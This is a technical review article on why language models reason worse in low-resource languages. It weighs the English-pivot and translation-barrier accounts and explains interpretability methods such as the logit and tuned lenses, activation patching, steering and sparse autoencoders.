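# Where multilingual reasoning breaks down in language models: the English pivot and the loss at output

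## Where do the two accounts agree, and where do they part?

Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. Most of them handle many languages with a single set of weights, but not equally well. Accuracy tends to be highest in English, which dominates the training text of most models, and lower in low-resource languages such as Swahili or Telugu, for which training text is scarce. The gap remains even when the same questions are asked in each language.

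Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, give an example from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They gave the model a problem about oranges in Swahili, and it wrote out its working in English before answering. The errors appear in that working, which includes the remark "This is confusing", leaves out the condition that one orange is bad, and leads to an incorrect answer. The model can usually solve problems at this level when they are in English. On the easiest tier of Polymath, a benchmark that poses the same mathematics problems in many languages, it got 96.5 per cent right in English and 29.3 per cent in Swahili.

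There are two current explanations for such failures. The first is that the fault lies in the middle of the network, where processing leans towards English and other languages fit badly. The second is that the model often has the right answer by the middle of the network but loses it while turning it into words of the required language. Nearly all the evidence for either explanation comes from open models of about 4 to 70 billion parameters, because the experiments need access to a network's internal values, which developers of closed models do not release.

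### From text to the next token

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe what happens next for Llama-2, an open model family from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest version, 80 in the largest). Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, and adds it to what is already there:

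$$x_j = x_{j-1} + \Delta_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at one position after layer $j$, and $\Delta_j$ is the update that layer $j$ computes for that position. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. All hidden states in a model have the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can read one, copy it elsewhere or alter it at any layer.

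After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix called the output projection, or unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the hidden state is that token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass.

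Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" with the translation left blank. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly produced 花 ("flower"). The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output projection to hidden states from earlier layers, to examine the middle layers. The most probable token there was the English word "flower", which is in neither the prompt nor the correct answer.

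### A shared middle

Wendler and colleagues describe Llama-2's middle layers as a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to those of other languages, because English made up 89.7 per cent of the model's training text. They do not accept the literal English-pivot account, in which the model translates its input into English, works on it in English and translates the result back. Much of what the middle hidden states contain points in directions that have little bearing on the next token in any language. In their view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

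The English pivot describes how a model processes other languages, but it does not by itself explain errors. To explain them, the account must also claim that a model performs worse in a language when the text maps poorly onto the English-leaning space, or when the lean toward English distorts the text's meaning. Wendler and colleagues raise distortion as a possibility for future work to examine, but their experiments do not establish it.

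Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, put forward a wider version of the same picture, with a name borrowed from a theory of how the human brain stores meaning. Early layers map the input into a shared space, middle layers compute in that space, and late layers verbalise the result. The hypothesis covers computer code, arithmetic, images and sound as well as human languages, and it makes two predictions that one can check. If $M$ is the mapping into the shared space, $w$ a sentence, $w'$ its translation and $u$ an unrelated sentence in the language of $w'$, then

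$$\text{sim}(M(w), M(w')) > \text{sim}(M(w), M(u))$$

so that a sentence lies closer to its own translation than to an unrelated sentence in the language of that translation. The other prediction concerns the dominant language of the training text. After a Chinese sentence opening that means "This paper is so hard to", the hidden state in an English-dominated model should lie nearer to the English word "write" than to its Chinese equivalent. English has no special standing here. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers lean towards Chinese even when the input is English.

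Wu and colleagues tested whether the shared space affects the output, since it could be a by-product of training that plays no part in it. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the output in a chosen direction. They took the difference between the hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was continuing Spanish and Chinese texts. The sentiment of the continuations generally shifted as intended, and the English words worked about as well as steering words from the text's own language. This is fair evidence that the model uses the shared space, but it doesn't show whether the space causes wrong answers in Spanish or Chinese. Wu and colleagues do warn, however, that heavy reliance on the dominant language could be harmful.

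*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the rival account. It divides a model's work into task-solving, in which the middle layers find the concept that the answer has to express, and translation, in which the last few layers render that concept in the target language. This translation happens inside the network, whether or not anyone has asked for a translation. The paper hypothesizes that failures at this late step account for a large proportion of poor output, especially in low-resource target languages. In its test on single-word translation, these failures made up more than half of all errors for most language pairs.

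Both accounts require a middle stage in which the model holds the answer in a form not yet tied to the target language, since an answer can get lost in translation only if the model already had it. Bafna and colleagues explicitly draw on the Llama-2 findings when they assume this stage, but their account does not require it to be in English, and a mixture of well-resourced languages would also work. Both accounts predict "flower" in the middle layers and 花 at the end, so observing this pattern cannot decide between them. The detour is not itself a fault, since Llama-2 passed through "flower" and gave the right answer.

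The two accounts disagree about where errors arise, and this affects which fixes look promising. If the loss occurs late in the network, developers could redesign or retrain the last layers and keep the rest, which already works. If task-solving itself fails, Bafna and colleagues see more promise in external translation systems placed around the model. The 2026 paper *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* uses external translation on the input side. Its method, LUAR, trains a model to call a separate translator when the model's own direct reasoning is unreliable.

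### Five places where an answer can fail

"The middle" and "the output" are too broad for sorting experiments. An answer can go wrong at five sites, and I illustrate each below with a hypothetical error in translating the French word that should become 花.

1. The model does not understand the input. The hidden states that it builds from "fleur" never come to represent a flower, and every later step works on another concept or on none.
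2. The computation in the middle goes wrong, or English skews it. The model registers the French noun correctly and then drifts to a neighbouring idea. English offers one path for such a drift: "flower" is also a verb, "fleur" is not, and a hidden state that leaned on the English word might end up as 开花, "to bloom".
3. The model chooses the wrong output language. It has the concept, and it writes "flower", or repeats "fleur".
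4. The model chooses the right language but the wrong word. It writes 草, which is Chinese and means "grass".
5. The output projection misranks a good final state. The last hidden state contains what is needed to single out 花, yet the row of some other token gives a higher logit.

When Bafna and colleagues gave Telugu words to Aya-23, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned for 23 languages other than Telugu, the right concept seldom appeared at any layer in any language, even when the target language was French. That is a failure to understand the input. When the target was Marathi, correct words in other languages appeared in the middle layers but vanished towards the end, and the correct Marathi word did not replace them.

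The final answer alone seldom shows where the error occurred. A model that writes 草 may have misread "fleur", made an error in the middle layers, or chosen the wrong Chinese word at the end, or the projection may have misranked the tokens despite a good final state. A model that writes "flower" may have selected the wrong language, or the projection may have ranked an English token above a Chinese one that the final state supported equally well. Accuracy scores therefore cannot settle the dispute, however many languages they cover.

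Of the sites listed, the English-pivot account attributes errors to misunderstood input and skewed computation, while the translation-barrier account attributes them to the choice of language and the choice of word. Both can be right about the same model. Aya-23, for example, has trouble reading Telugu and writing Marathi. The remaining question is what share of the errors arises at each site, and the shares probably vary with the source and target languages.

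Bafna and colleagues report that the target language also affects task-solving. Given Spanish words, Aya-23 reached the right concept less often when it had to answer in Amharic than when it had to answer in English. Such an error counts as a failure in the middle stage, even though the requirement to answer in Amharic caused it. The middle stage is therefore largely, but not fully, independent of the target language, and any clean division of errors between task-solving and output is approximate.

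The output projection has its own line because "lost at the final token projection" is often used loosely to mean "lost in the last few layers", which is a different claim. The last layers add updates to the residual stream and can turn a state that favours 花 into one that favours 草. The projection that follows is a single fixed matrix. If the state already favours 草 before the projection, the matrix only converts that state into token scores. Bafna and colleagues place the loss in the last few layers, and they observe the switch to the target language at around the last four.

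To show that the projection is at fault, one would need evidence, independent of its own ranking, that the final state was good. A separately trained readout that recovers 花 from the same hidden state would be such evidence. 花 outranks 草 when its row of the projection matrix has the larger dot product with the state, so information that distinguishes the two words can have almost no effect on the ranking if it lies in directions along which their rows barely differ. A better matrix might fix that problem, but it could not recover information that the last layers had already destroyed.

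### Reasoning in one pass and reasoning on the page

Everything that happens to "fleur" happens within one forward pass. Qwen3-4B, the reasoning model in the orange problem, also writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. This series of steps can run to thousands of tokens, each of which needs a new forward pass. "Multilingual reasoning" covers both the hidden computation within a pass and the written steps, and an English pivot can occur in either. Anyone can see a pivot by reading the trace, but detecting one in the hidden states takes tools such as the logit lens. Kang and colleagues found that the models they tested wrote their traces overwhelmingly in English, whatever the language of the question, but often returned to the language of the question in their final responses.

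They divide the written process into understanding the question, reasoning in English and generating the response. These stages resemble the five sites listed earlier, but each spans many forward passes. While a model writes an English trace, English is the target language of every pass, so the translation barrier can cause few errors until the final response. In a mathematics problem, even that response is essentially a numeral, which hardly needs translating, so such problems are a poor test for losses at output. Word translation has the opposite bias, because it requires almost no reasoning between understanding the word and producing its translation. This difference in tasks may explain some of the apparent conflict between the two accounts.

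A correct answer is also weak evidence of which language the model reasoned in. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a method for training models to show working that a Swahili-speaking student should be able to follow. It scores the answer and the reasoning trace separately, because a model can reach the right number by reasoning in English and leave the student unable to follow the working.

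Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to measure how much reasoning models do before they write it out. They gave 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages to versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and made each model write its reasoning trace in the language of the question. They then cut the trace off at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately. With no trace, the 32-billion-parameter model was right on the first attempt about a fifth of the time in English, French and Chinese.

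To leave out answers that the model could simply copy from its own earlier steps, the researchers computed

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,(1 - g(r))\,dr$$

where $a(r)$ is accuracy with a fraction $r$ of the trace visible and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct cases in which the answer already stands in the visible part. For the largest model this "latent reasoning score" was 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems it fell to 0.06 and 0.00, so the effect belongs to easy sums. Part of it is probably memory. When the researchers changed one number in problems that the models had solved without a trace, the models, again without a trace, still produced the old answer in roughly three cases out of ten.

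In the same experiment, the hidden states stayed close to those for the English version of the problem even when the model wrote its trace in another well-resourced language, such as Chinese or Russian. When it wrote in Telugu, the hidden states were further from the English ones.

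## How can researchers tell what a model holds at each layer?

A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, with no labels to show which ones stand for "flower" or "Chinese". To find out what it holds, researchers either convert it into something readable, such as a ranking of words, or alter it during a forward pass and see how the output changes. Each method detects some of the five kinds of fault and misses others.

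### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from a 2020 blog post by a writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist. It sends a hidden state $h$ from a middle layer straight through the model's last steps, which are a normalisation, the output projection $W$ and the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{norm}(h))$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens omits the updates that all later layers would normally add to $h$ before the output projection. It therefore gives the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

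Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and the vocabulary had three tokens. The first dimension gives the strength of the concept "flower", and the second gives the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. After normalisation, the state is (2, 0) in a middle layer and (1.6, −1.2) after the last layer.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Middle logit | Middle probability | Final logit | Final probability |
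|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (1.5, 1) | 3.0 | 71% | 1.2 | 14% |
| 花 ("flower") | (1, −1) | 2.0 | 26% | 2.8 | 71% |
| 草 ("grass") | (0, −1) | 0.0 | 4% | 1.2 | 14% |

The lens gives "flower" in the middle and 花 at the end, as it does for Llama-2. The middle state has a zero in its language dimension, but "flower" still scores higher than 花 there because its row has a larger concept component. Wendler and colleagues sketch a similar explanation for why English tokens lead in the middle layers.

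A token doesn't always identify a language, since one such as "an" belongs to English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are single tokens, and for the other languages they dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English translation. *Getting More from Less* (2024) also warns that such overlaps produce errors. Longer answers need a different score, so *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) estimates the probability of a whole phrase at each layer.

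When correct words appear in the middle layers but are gone by the end, this suggests that the model chose the wrong language or word. A neighbouring concept in the middle layers suggests a skewed computation. If no correct word appears at any layer, the model may have misunderstood the input, or it may hold the concept in directions that the output projection ignores. Wendler and colleagues note that the lens cannot detect any part of a state at right angles to the token vectors, although later layers can still use that part. The lens also cannot reveal a faulty output projection, because it uses the same matrix.

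### A correction for each layer

In the toy example, the first dimension means "flower" at every layer, but Belrose and colleagues found that in real networks the same feature can take a different form at different layers. A lens built for the last layer may therefore decode earlier layers incorrectly. In more than half of the layers of two models they examined, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token.

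They also measured the lens's bias by comparing the average probability it gives each token, over a large body of text, with the average from the model's final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two models from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

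Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned correction in front of the output projection:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell))$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The bias shrank considerably, and predictions from the middle layers became readable in models where they had been nonsense. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) treats the error that remains after training as a measure of how poorly a layer's states match the format of the last layer.

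Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. Suppose that the state after layer 20 stands for the English word "flower", and that the model goes on to produce 花. The training would then train $A_{20}$ to turn "flower" into 花, so the lens would show 花 at layer 20 whether or not the model had passed through English.

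That is a good reason to distrust the tuned lens on this question, but it doesn't make the plain lens accurate. The bias in GPT-Neo also doesn't show that the plain lens favours English in Llama-2, because the plain lens works especially badly on the GPT-Neo family and the measurement covers the whole vocabulary without separating it by language.

The tuned lens makes earlier layers readable, so a concept missing there is better evidence that the model misunderstood the input than it would be with the plain lens. But if a model regularly loses Marathi words in its last layers, the tuned lens's correction may learn to reproduce the loss, and the middle layers will then look as bad as the output. Neither lens can reveal a faulty projection.

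### Tests of the English reading

The toy example shows how a language-neutral state can look English. English tokens are so common in training data that their rows in the output matrix may end up longer, or better aligned with concepts, than the rows of their translations. The lens would then favour English even if the states in the middle layers were language-neutral.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the problem by applying three methods to the same hidden states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the plain lens and the tuned lens, they generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and used a separate program to identify the language. The third method does not use the output matrix. At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes each language's hidden states as a cloud of points, and determined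 which cloud a new state most probably belonged to.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain lens detected the most English. The tuned lens shifted the readings towards the language of the question, which Bayazit and colleagues consider consistent with the concern that training absorbs the English signal. The mixture method also detected much less English than the plain lens, especially between the halfway and three-quarter points of the network. This gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

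The mixture method's results do not show that the plain lens is wrong. The researchers fitted the clouds to states sorted by input language, so the method responds to any trace of that language, including traces that play no part in working out the answer. A state could sit in the French cloud and still carry its concept in an English-leaning form. Bayazit and colleagues say that, with no ground truth to compare against, they cannot tell which method comes closest to the model's actual computation.

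A newer instrument has a related problem. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, corrects for the change of coordinates without training on the model's final predictions. For each layer, one calculates how a small change in the hidden state would shift the final state at the same position and at later ones, and averages the result over about a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix $J_\ell$, and the reading is

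$$p = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

The objection to the tuned lens is weaker here because researchers don't optimise $J_\ell$ to reproduce the output. But the average depends on the texts used to compute it.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) built two Jacobian lenses that differed only in the texts used to fit them, one from English web pages and the other from Chinese ones. They applied both to the same hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B after a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom. The English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese for London. On Ministral-3-8B, the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100 per cent of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted to different texts in the same language gave different top tokens for 1 to 10 per cent.

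For 39 of the 80 prompts on Qwen, the predominant script across the layers was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the other lens. This split became less common when He and colleagues raised the number of fitting texts from 100 to 300, so part of it may come from small samples, but the rate at which the two lenses gave different top tokens hardly changed. The plain logit lens isn't fitted to texts, so this particular criticism doesn't apply to it. Still, the experiment shows that the language of a decoded token can depend on the lens, even when the model's internal state is the same.

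However, the plain lens does not find English in every model, so it does not always favour English. *Getting More from Less* reports no hidden English stage in Qwen1.5, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers of a model called CAT-Thinking, even on a question in English. The readings evidently depend on some property of the model. That property could still be the output matrix, because each model learns its own from the same mix of languages as the rest of its weights. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the output matrix from that of the other weights.

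### Similarity between translations

Cosine similarity avoids the output matrix altogether. Researchers run a sentence and its translation through the model, take a hidden state $a$ from one run and $b$ from the other at the same layer, and compute

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It means little without a baseline, because a few dimensions with very large values can dominate it. For example, the states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, but without the first dimension their similarity is 0. Belrose and colleagues found two such outlier dimensions at layer 4 of Pythia-12B, where they dominate the rest. Wu and colleagues' test of the semantic hub uses an unrelated sentence as a baseline.

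If a model's hidden state for a Telugu sentence is no closer to the state for its English translation than to the state for a random English sentence, the model has probably not understood the Telugu. Similarity that is merely lower than for French is weaker evidence, because part of any hidden state records which language the text is in, and that part should differ. High similarity doesn't rule out later faults, since two states can agree almost perfectly on the concept while one of them leads to the wrong output language, the wrong word or a misranked token.

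### Showing that the model uses a state

None of the methods so far shows that what researchers can read from a hidden state affects the answer. "Flower" might be legible in the middle layers as a by-product, while the model uses other directions in the hidden state to produce 花. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens against this objection. They identified the directions on which the lens depended most and removed them from the hidden state as the model ran. These directions tended to matter disproportionately to the model's output as well, which is decent evidence that the lens reads information the model uses.

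Activation patching builds the intervention into the method. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, run a model on a source prompt $S$ and a target prompt $T$, and during the second run they overwrite one hidden state with its counterpart from the first:

$$h^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h^{(j)}(S)$$

The later layers then continue from the altered state. In one experiment by Dumas and colleagues, the source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. If the output stays 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon", the copied state contained neither the source language nor the source concept in usable form. If it becomes "limone", Italian for "lemon", the patch carried over the language but not the concept. If it becomes "libro", Italian for "book", the patch carried over both. The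 researchers saw these three outcomes in that order as they moved the patch to later layers of Llama-2-7B.

The useful information from a patch is how late in the network it works. After the last layer, patching in any donor state produces the donor's answer, because only the output projection remains.

Patching can also separate faults that look alike in the output. Suppose a model correctly translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese as 花 but mistranslates the Telugu word for "flower". Researchers can copy the state at the end of the French word into the same place in the Telugu run. If that corrects the answer, the later layers can produce the right word, and the fault was in understanding the Telugu. If the answer stays wrong, the fault may lie later, or the patch may have missed the place that carries the information.

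### Why a patch needs controls

Even a successful repair has several possible explanations. The French run may have supplied the concept of a flower, or something common to all successful runs, such as a clear signal to answer in Chinese. Or almost any disturbance might have moved the Telugu run away from a bad answer.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, compare several donors to tell these possibilities apart:

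- A matched donor comes from a successful run on the same item. It carries the content together with everything else.
- A shuffled donor comes from a successful run on a different item, say the French word for "snow". If it works as well as the matched donor, the content of the donor was not what helped.
- A mean donor averages the states of all the successful runs, which dilutes the individual items and keeps what they share. Averaging also shortens the vector, so Qian and Scherrer stretch it back to the usual length. Otherwise a failure might only reflect a weak signal.
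- A mean difference is the average successful state minus the average failing one. They add it to the failing run's own state, to see whether a push in a single direction is enough.

A random control helps rule out the possibility that an intervention changes the output merely by disturbing the model. When Qian and Scherrer removed selected components from a donor state, they also tested removing an equal amount of randomly chosen components, so that they could attribute the effect to the selected ones. For a whole state, the control would be a random vector of the same length. These comparisons matter because, in their experiment, a matched donor seemed to cause a switch to English that turned out not to require matching content.

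A patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the model lacks the signal. Qian and Scherrer changed only the state at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, and they warn that a signal with no effect there may be at other positions or spread over several layers.

Adding the mean difference is one form of steering, which replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chosen direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Steering is the most direct test for a wrong choice of output language. If a model writes "flower" and steering towards Chinese changes the output to 花, the model had represented the right concept and only the output language was wrong.

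Changing hidden states can also test whether a lean towards English does harm. *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capability of LLMs and LVLMs through Representation Engineering* (2025) describes vectors that push hidden states away from English while a model reads a question in another language. These vectors lowered performance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images as well as text. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to connect images with text mainly in English, so the push damages those connections. This is evidence against treating every lean towards English as a defect. But a large enough push in any direction can degrade a model, so a comparison with a random vector of equal length is needed to tell how much of the drop comes from losing English in particular.

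### Sparse features

Steering and patching move many things at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to split a hidden state into separately meaningful parts. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild the state from a dictionary of directions, far more numerous than the state's own dimensions, while using only a few of them at a time:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f a_f d_f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

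Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, $a_f$ is its strength in this state, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. Ideally, one feature would respond to flowers in any language and another to Chinese text, so when the model gave a wrong answer, researchers could see which feature was missing.

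This analysis misses the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which can be large. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity as $1 - \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ and obtained 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma-3-4B, but 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. Failing to find a feature in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore almost no evidence that the model lacks it. When a feature does appear, researchers still need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

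He and colleagues applied the same technique to the rows of the output matrix. This breaks each token's score down into contributions from shared features, and "London" and 伦敦 have the same leading feature. At that layer, the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses had different top tokens on 51 per cent of prompts, but the leading feature was the same on 75 per cent. Much of the apparent conflict over language is therefore about which of two words the lens prints for overlapping content. The technique can also show which features give a wrong token its advantage in the output projection, but it can't show that the final state should have produced a better ranking.

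An autoencoder describes a state but not how the model got from one state to the next. Transcoders address the second problem. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the state at each position. A transcoder imitates the feed-forward part with sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that appears at one layer can contribute directly to later layers as well. If $z_\ell$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell$, the imitation of the feed-forward output at layer $\ell'$ is

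$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Researchers use this to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose links show how strongly one feature drives another. For "fleur", the graph might link features of the French word to a general flower feature, which combines with a feature for Chinese output to produce 花. The path would break near its start if the model failed to understand the word, and near its end if it failed to translate it. Of the methods described here, only this one is meant to show the whole path.

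However, the route is traced through the imitation, which may differ from the model. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* that their transcoders explain about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are smaller than most models in the multilingual experiments. The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to one word over another. To confirm a link, researchers still have to intervene in the original network.

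### What each account predicts

The table gives predictions for a question that a model answers correctly in English and wrongly in another language, assuming adequate controls. Under the pivot account, some errors also arise because text maps poorly onto the shared space, but these are hard to tell from failures of understanding. The pivot column therefore covers the more distinctive case, where the model registers the input and the lean towards English then distorts it. The table has no column for misranking by the output projection, because detecting it requires a separate readout of the final state.

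| Method | English-pivot account | Translation barrier | Failure of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | English words for a neighbouring, wrong concept in the middle layers | The right concept in English or another language, then the wrong word or language at the end | No correct word in any language at any layer |
| Tuned lens | The wrong concept in the middle, perhaps already in the target language | The right concept in the middle, unless the correction has learned to copy the late error | No correct word, even in layers where the lens works well on other items |
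| Cosine similarity | Close to the translation at first, then a drift towards a related but different meaning | As close to the translation as on correctly answered items, until the late layers | Hardly closer to the translation than to an unrelated sentence |
| Activation patching | A matched donor repairs the answer only from the layer where the distortion has happened | A middle-layer concept from a successful run brings no repair; the failing run's own concept works in a prompt with an easier target language | A matched donor at the input word repairs the answer |
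| Steering | A push away from English in the middle layers restores the meaning | A push towards the target language corrects the language, though perhaps not the word | Neither push helps |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features of the right concept appear, then give way to those of a neighbouring one | Features of the right concept persist; those for the target language or word are weak or wrong | Features of the right concept never appear |
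| Cross-layer transcoder | The path leads from the right input features through English-leaning ones to a wrong concept | The path reaches the right concept and breaks on the way to the target word | No path connects the input word to the right concept |

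## Do models pass through English on the way to an answer?

People believed that language models think in English before anyone had tested it. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". There was some indirect evidence for this, since models often do better on questions in other languages if they first translate the question into English. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues looked inside the three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) to see whether their processing also passed through English. Llama-2 is an old model by now and learned mostly from English text, so its behaviour is only a starting point for understanding language models in general.

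### The Llama-2 experiments

The experiments needed prompts with only one sensible next word, and that word had to belong to a single language. Wendler and colleagues used three tasks. The translation task is the one that ends in "fleur". The repetition task gives four Chinese words, each written twice, and then a fifth written once, which the model has to repeat. The cloze task gives a definition with the defined word missing, such as "is used to play sports like soccer and basketball", and the model has to supply "ball". Two solved examples come first to show what kind of answer is expected.

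The 139 single-token Chinese words in the test also have single-token English translations, so the logit lens's probabilities for the two are directly comparable at every layer. But only 55 per cent of the 56 French words, 43 per cent of the 104 German words and 13 per cent of the 115 Russian words fit into one token. For words split into several tokens, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. This slightly overstates the word's probability, since a token such as "fl" begins many words besides "flower".

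All three sizes of Llama-2 behaved alike on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rose sharply. It then declined while the Chinese word's probability rose, slowly at first and then sharply in the last five layers. French, German and Russian answers followed the same pattern.

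In the repetition task, the English word still became probable first in most languages. This is more surprising, because copying a word requires no translation and might not require using its meaning at all. The exception was Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English one or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because every Chinese word in the test has its own token in the model's vocabulary. If they are right, the detour through English depends partly on how a model splits words into tokens, and a vocabulary with more tokens for other languages would shorten it.

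They also ran the tests in Estonian on the 7-billion-parameter version. Only one of their 99 Estonian words fits into a single token. When the model translated into Estonian, the correct English word again led in the middle layers. The Estonian cloze task was too hard for the model, which got no answers right. Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, behaved like Llama-2 when tested in Chinese.

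### What the hidden states contain besides English

A high probability for "flower" in the middle layers could mean that the model has translated its input into English and is working on the translation. Wendler and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of each hidden state bears on the choice of the next token at all. They call the measure token energy. If $\hat{U}$ is the output matrix with every row scaled to length 1, and $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

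$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top \rVert_F^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token rows, and the denominator is the average squared cosine between pairs of token rows. A value of 100 per cent would mean the state is as close to the token rows as they are to one another. A low value means most of the state points in directions that have little effect on the logits.

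They combined this measure with the entropy of the lens's prediction, which expresses how undecided the prediction is. With 32,000 tokens, a completely even spread has an entropy of about 15 bits, and a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. For translation into Chinese, the 80 layers of the largest model fall into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | Leading language |
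|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpret the first phase as the model combining tokens into words and larger units of meaning. In the second phase, the state represents a concept and is closer to the English word for it than to the Chinese one. In the third, the model turns the concept into a Chinese word and discards information it doesn't need to predict the next token.

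In the second phase, the lens assigns nearly all the probability to an English word, but the state is no closer to the token rows than in the first phase, when the lens produced nothing readable. If the model had finished translating into English by layer 60, its state should resemble the one from which it writes "flower", with a token energy closer to that of the last layers. The low token energy therefore counts against a literal translation and fits the researchers' idea of a concept space. But the prompts were single-word exercises, which Wendler and colleagues themselves call "toy-like".

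### From single words to running text

Wu and colleagues studied ordinary sentences. They first tested whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence, using 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They ran the test on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, the mostly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training text is fairly balanced across many languages. To measure closeness, they compared the hidden states at the last token of each sentence and subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs.

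These models tend to switch to their main language once a sentence is complete, so the last state of a Chinese sentence might resemble English simply because the model is about to write English. To prevent this, the researchers added "This represents" to each English sentence and a Chinese equivalent to each Chinese one, so that the text always broke off mid-sentence. In all four models, the states of translated pairs were closer to each other than those of mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

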